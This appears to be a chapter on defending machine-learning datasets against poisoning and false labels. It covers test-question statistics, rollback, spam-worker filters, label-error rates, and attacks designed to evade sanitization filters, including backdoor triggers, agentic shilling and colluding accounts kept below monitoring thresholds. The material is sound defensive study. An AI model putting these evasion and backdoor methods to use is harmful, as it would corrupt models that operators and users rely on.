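Gradual drift is easy to miss when the operator compares each new model only with the previous one. Testing every new model on a *frozen reference set* can reveal a large change that happened in many small steps. This is a collection of examples whose labels the operator has verified and does not update with public contributions. The fixed set of known examples that Bursztein recommended for spam filters serves this purpose.

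In the running-average example, the operator could refuse any update that moves the average more than 5 from its original value of 50. The attacker could then raise the average to at most 55 and get values of at most 65 accepted.

The same rule would block a correct update if honest values rose to 60, and the detector would stay out of date until somebody verified the change and set a new reference value. If the operator instead adopted the current average as the new reference, the attacker could raise the average by another 5 after each change. Reaching 90 would take seven changes, or 21 months at one per quarter.

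A strict comparison of image fingerprints can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018 and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints. The check would keep only that third of the collection, even though many of the other images still online had probably only been resized or compressed.

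### Restoring an earlier version

If a model has been trained on false data, the operator can restore a version from before the attack (a *rollback*). This requires saved copies of the model and a dated record of contributions. If the operator can identify the false contributions, they can remove them and retrain on the rest. Otherwise, they have to discard everything received since the attack began, including the honest contributions.

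A short campaign is fairly easy to undo because its dates are clear. An operator who trained on the last 30 days of posts could leave out the four days of Operation Google and lose only the honest posts from those days.

After gradual drift, the operator may not know which earlier version to restore. In the network attack with 5% weekly growth, the previous week's detector would already have learned from junk traffic. Restoring a much older one would remove the junk, but also everything the detector had learned about real changes since then. To help choose, the operator can test each saved model on a frozen reference set and see when the results began to change.

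Poisoned snapshots are hard to recall once people have downloaded them. Wikipedia could publish a corrected version, but every developer who used the old one would have to find out about the correction, replace the data and retrain their model.

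## Which false labels are hardest to detect

Somebody has to find false contributions before an operator can delete them and retrain. Lies that leave a clear pattern in a contributor's answers are easier to find than those that leave none. The table ranks seven kinds of contribution from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Contribution | What might reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Agreement with other people no better than chance | Paid workers who guess |
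| One repeated answer | Answers that hardly vary, and no correct answers on items with any other label | PhishTank accounts that always vote "phishing" |
| Consistent lies | A very high error rate on test questions | Paid workers who always contradict the consensus |
| Lies on a few chosen items | Accounts that are wrong together on the same items | Trusted spam reporters who lie about one mailing |
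| Lies where honest people disagree | Disagreements that always favour the same outcome | Disguised workers who judge smiles |
| True labels on altered items | Near-identical items with conflicting labels | Android apps with a malicious file added |
| Sincere answers on selected items | An unusual mix of items | Leaderboard votes on prompts that suit one model |

The order is approximate. Test questions expose a lone consistent liar faster than they expose a guesser. But consistent liars agree with one another, so a large number of them can make honest labelers look unreliable, which guessers cannot do.

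For altered items and selected prompts, where the labels are honest, the operator has to examine the items instead of the contributors.

### How many test questions it takes

Suppose honest contributors get 20% of test questions wrong. The operator is willing to flag 5% of them by mistake (the false-alarm rate) and wants to catch 80% of liars (the power of the test). If a liar gets a share p of the questions wrong, the number of questions needed is roughly

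$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8}+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.2}\right)^2$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The next table applies the formula to yes/no questions, on the assumption that a liar judges each item as well as anyone else and then gives the opposite answer.

| Behaviour | Share of test questions wrong | Questions needed |
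|---|---|---|
| Lies every time | 80% | 3 |
| Guesses | 50% | 13 |
| Lies on one item in six | 30% | 109 |
| Lies on one item in 100 | 20.6% | about 27,700 |
| Lies only on the target | 20% | no number is enough |

The formula is rough for very small numbers. An exact calculation for the first row gives four questions, and the operator flags anyone who gets at least three wrong. That rule catches 82% of these liars and flags 2.7% of honest people.

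In the third row, the operator would flag anyone with 29 or more wrong answers out of 109. Honest people average 22 wrong answers and liars average 33, which is close enough that the two groups overlap. A paid job may have only about a hundred test questions, so the operator would have to use all of them on each worker.

Test questions cannot catch a contributor who gives a false label only to the target item. The operator must already know the answer to a test question, and the target needs a label because its answer is unknown.

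A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 honest contributors. If the crowd also included 100 people who lie on one item in six, the test would catch about 80 of them, but 86% of everyone it flagged would be honest. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of honest people flagged to ten, but each contributor would have to answer about 263 test questions.

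### Careless workers are less random than filters assume

When test questions are scarce, operators often look for people who disagree with everyone else. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to decide whether posts were for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement was lower than expected, and the researchers found several prolific workers who were labelling posts without reading them. These workers had met the platform's usual entry requirements, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks.

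The researchers then compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven other people who had labelled the same post. They removed anyone who agreed with that majority less than 25% of the time. This limit is so lenient that someone who picked one of the three labels at random would usually pass, since they would agree about a third of the time. A worker who always chose "neither" would agree much more often, because most of the posts were neither.

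*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compared three filters of this general kind on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers, partly with attention checks and records of how people worked. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered 16 survey questions about their work were spammers.

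The researchers also tested the filters on simulated spammers. All three filters worked well against spammers who answered at random. Only one, MACE, worked against spammers who always gave the most common answer, and only on the harmful-language ratings. MACE estimates how often each person answers without considering the item and which answers they give when they do so.

Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from honest raters, and those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than keeping everybody. On the harmful-language ratings, the best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people, which was at most five people, although there were 19 spammers. The spammers probably wanted to finish quickly, and someone who wanted to deceive the operator could presumably blend in even better.

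### How many labels are wrong without an attack

An operator who finds a false label still doesn't know whether it came from an attacker or from an honest mistake.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured ordinary labeling errors in ten widely used datasets. In their method, *confident learning*, a model predicts the label of each example without having trained on it, and examples are flagged if the prediction strongly conflicts with the recorded label. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. The team counted an error if fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label.

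The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, had a rate of 5.83%. These are minimum estimates, because nobody checked the examples the method had not flagged.

A targeted attack can need only a few false labels. Five false copies of TikTok in a training set of about 33,000 apps were usually enough to make a malware detector flag the real app. If 3.3% of that training set were already mislabelled, the five copies would be hidden among more than 1,000 ordinary errors and would raise the error rate by 0.015 percentage points. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen labels has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so it could not detect the change.

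Checking only suspicious labels helps, but it still takes a lot of work. On average, 51% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only 54 of 275 flagged labels were wrong. Reviewers would also have to work out which errors were deliberate.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Many automatic filters look for examples unlike the rest of the data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One measured each example's distance from the average of its class, another its distance from its nearest neighbours, and a third how badly a model fitted it. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class before training.

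The filters stopped all the earlier attacks in the study, but those attacks ignored the possibility of a filter. The researchers therefore designed three new ones, using two ideas:

- Place the false examples close together. Each then has near neighbours, and a model has more reason to fit the whole cluster than it would to fit one isolated example.
- Treat the filter's limits as constraints. A program searches for the most damaging examples that still fall within the accepted distance from the class average.

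Koh and colleagues' new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, even with the defences in place, by adding about 124 poisoned messages (3%) to 4,137. The attacks also raised the error rate of a model that judged film reviews from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues also prove that, for two common kinds of linear model and under certain conditions, an attacker needs only two distinct examples, one for each class, repeated many times. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker could vary each copy slightly.

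In the experiment, the attacker had more information than a member of the public would, including the clean training data and the test set. Each false "message" was also only a list of word counts that might not correspond to any readable e-mail, so a person might have noticed what the filters missed.

A filter can also fail because it checks for the wrong kind of anomaly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested one that flags text a language model would be unlikely to produce. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so the filter mostly flagged clean examples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, where random flagging would catch 5% of poisoned examples, the filter caught 2.8% of those in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and none in two other datasets.

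Reversing the filter to flag unusually predictable text would have worked well in the two datasets where it caught no poisoned examples. In those datasets, a random poisoned example was more predictable than a random clean one over 90% of the time. But an operator who had not yet seen the attack would have had no reason to reverse the filter.

### False labels between similar classes

An attacker who controls only the labels has to work with ordinary examples, but can choose which ones to mislabel. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested filters against one such attack, called FLIP, which calculates which labels to change so that a model trained on unaltered photographs will later respond to a hidden signal. The signal was a faint wave pattern added to a picture. With 1,500 false labels in CIFAR-10, or 3% of the total, the model classified 99.7% of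 trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only about three percentage points.

Many filters look for mislabelled examples using the internal features of a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam compared such features with those of DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on those labels. For each set of features, they checked whether each photograph's label matched the labels of its nearest neighbours. When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the check using the poisoned model's features ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. With DINOv2's features, the figure was 96.7%.

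They also retrained the model after each filter had deleted its suspects. The table shows how often the hidden signal still worked.

| Filter | Photographs deleted, of 50,000 | Trucks classified as deer | Dogs classified as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE, using the poisoned model | 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Confident learning, using DINOv2 | 2,981 (trucks) or 2,728 (dogs) | 51.3% | 67.3% |
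| Distance from class averages, using DINOv2 | 2,981 (trucks) or 2,728 (dogs) | 0.2% | 24.3% |

A model trained on clean labels also mistakes about 6% of dogs with the pattern for cats, so the attack accounts for only part of the 24.3%.

A false label is harder to detect when honest people might make the same mistake. Some dogs look like cats, and 265 photographs of dogs in the training set could be labelled "cat" and still match the labels of at least half of their nearest neighbours. No photograph of a truck could be labelled "deer" and do the same. The attacker who overturned close votes on smiles had a similar advantage.

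The way researchers score filters can be misleading. In the dog test, confident learning was slightly better than the class-average filter at ranking false labels above correct ones, but the attack was more than twice as successful after confident learning was used. Most of the score reflects how a filter ranks examples it would never delete, but the model is protected only when the false labels are near the top of the list, where the filter deletes examples.

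The class-average filter was the best filter but also the easiest to evade. It found only 1.4% of the false labels when the attacker knew how it worked and chose labels to fool it. The cruder check on neighbours found 58.5% of the same labels, but switching from one check to the other made no clear difference to the retrained model.

All these tests used one set of photographs and one type of model. DINOv2 was also trained on many similar photographs, so its features might be much less useful for medical scans or malware.

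### Correct labels on altered pictures

When an attacker alters a picture but leaves its label correct, comparing labels helps the operator less, and inspecting the pictures may not help much either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples of 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the altered pictures whose labels the attacker had left unchanged.

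Han and colleagues compared filters on seven attacks of this kind, and the results depended heavily on the attack. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and deletes the smaller, cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 4%, but three other attacks still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time. Another filter, FLARE, cut the success rates of all four to about 10% or less. But it deleted so much good data that the retrained model classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures correctly, down from about 95%.

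The paper's own method, SAGE, compares each picture with 22 that an expert has checked. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are confirmed examples of the attack. Against the same four attacks, SAGE reduced the success rate to between 13% and 46% and kept accuracy above 92%. It did better against three attacks that each aimed to make the model misclassify a single picture. It found at least 480 of the 500 altered pictures on average and deleted no more than 2% of the dataset. Against one of those three attacks, a filter called EPIC deleted about 40% of the dataset and found fewer than 100 of the altered pictures.

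SAGE's advantage comes from the two confirmed examples, which an operator may struggle to obtain. If 1% of the pictures are altered and inspectors miss 86% of them, they would have to check about 1,400 random pictures to expect to find two. Investigating a known incident might turn up examples sooner. Label spoofing poses a similar problem, although a file is easier to analyze than a photograph.

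### Groups that act alike

Acting together may still expose accounts that each lie about only one item. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) reviews methods that look for tightly connected groups of reviewers. According to the paper, older methods often rely on fixed thresholds, which are sensitive to the chosen settings and stop working when attackers change their behaviour.

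*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) tested five detectors of fake users, including two that look for groups of them. Earlier attacks left traces such as similar histories or shared templates. The new attack uses AI agents that give the fake accounts different roles, spread their activity over time and surround the false ratings with ordinary-looking ones. All five detectors did worse against it than against the earlier attacks.

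Honest people also act in groups. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the example of a homework deadline, which can send hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same problems. To avoid flagging honest users like these, a detector can flag only groups that look more unusual than any honest group, so it misses attackers who stay below that threshold. The paper studies people who use many accounts to copy a chatbot's abilities, but an operator looking for poisoners faces the same difficulty.

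The paper estimates how many colluding accounts could go undetected by imitating one type of honest user. In one set of real chatbot conversations, only 0.25% of users were of the type the attacker needed to imitate. Even so, about 14 colluding accounts among 100,000 could go undetected for twelve weeks. That number grows with the square root of the total number of accounts, so among ten million it would be about 140. A campaign that needs thousands of accounts would be detected, but ten accounts could be enough to promote a false note on X.

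An attacker who votes sincerely but chooses prompts that favor one model is even harder to distinguish from an ordinary user. Suppose thirty students in Zagreb compare chatbots for a class and write all their prompts in Croatian. Their votes could shift a leaderboard in the same direction as those of an attacker who chose Croatian because it suited one model. The students and the attacker both vote honestly, and the operator cannot see why they chose the language.

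### The honest people whom strict filters remove

A filter that treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith will remove some of the people whose answers are most useful. Suppose the majority is wrong on 10% of a set of yes/no items, and an expert is right 98% of the time, both on those items and on the rest. The expert agrees with the majority on 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% of items. An operator who used the majority as the answer key would conclude that the expert was wrong 11.6% of the time. An account that copied the majority would look perfect, although it was wrong five times as often as the expert.

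*Minority Reports* (2025) describes an earlier method that identifies adversarial workers by their repeated disagreements and removes them once the work is done. Under that method, these items would count more against the expert than against the copying account.

Test questions can cause similar harm if their answers are open to dispute. In the earlier test of 109 questions, with a limit of 28 wrong answers, 20 of the questions might concern a subject on which a tenth of the crowd sincerely disagrees with the operator. These people would have those 20 answers marked wrong and make ordinary mistakes on the other 89, averaging about 38 wrong answers. The test would flag more than 99% of them, or nearly 1,000 honest people in a crowd of 10,000, all on the same side of the dispute.

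Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real data. Once their filters had removed more than about 5% of contributors, the average labels moved away from those of the honest raters. The filters also reduced the variety of opinions, often because they removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. A dataset about harmful language could then lose the views of a group that finds certain remarks offensive when most people don't.

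The model in *NUTMEG* (2025) is designed to separate a minority's consistent views from careless answers by estimating a separate correct answer for each group of contributors. In simulations, it usually recovered both the majority's answer and the minority's. As the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22%. Some items had too few minority contributors to show whether an unusual answer was a real opinion or spam. An attacker could presumably exploit this by joining a small group and supplying most of its answers.

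Operators can avoid much of the harm by using only test questions with undisputed answers, which people on both sides of a dispute should get right. But an attacker can then answer every test question honestly and lie only on the disputed items.
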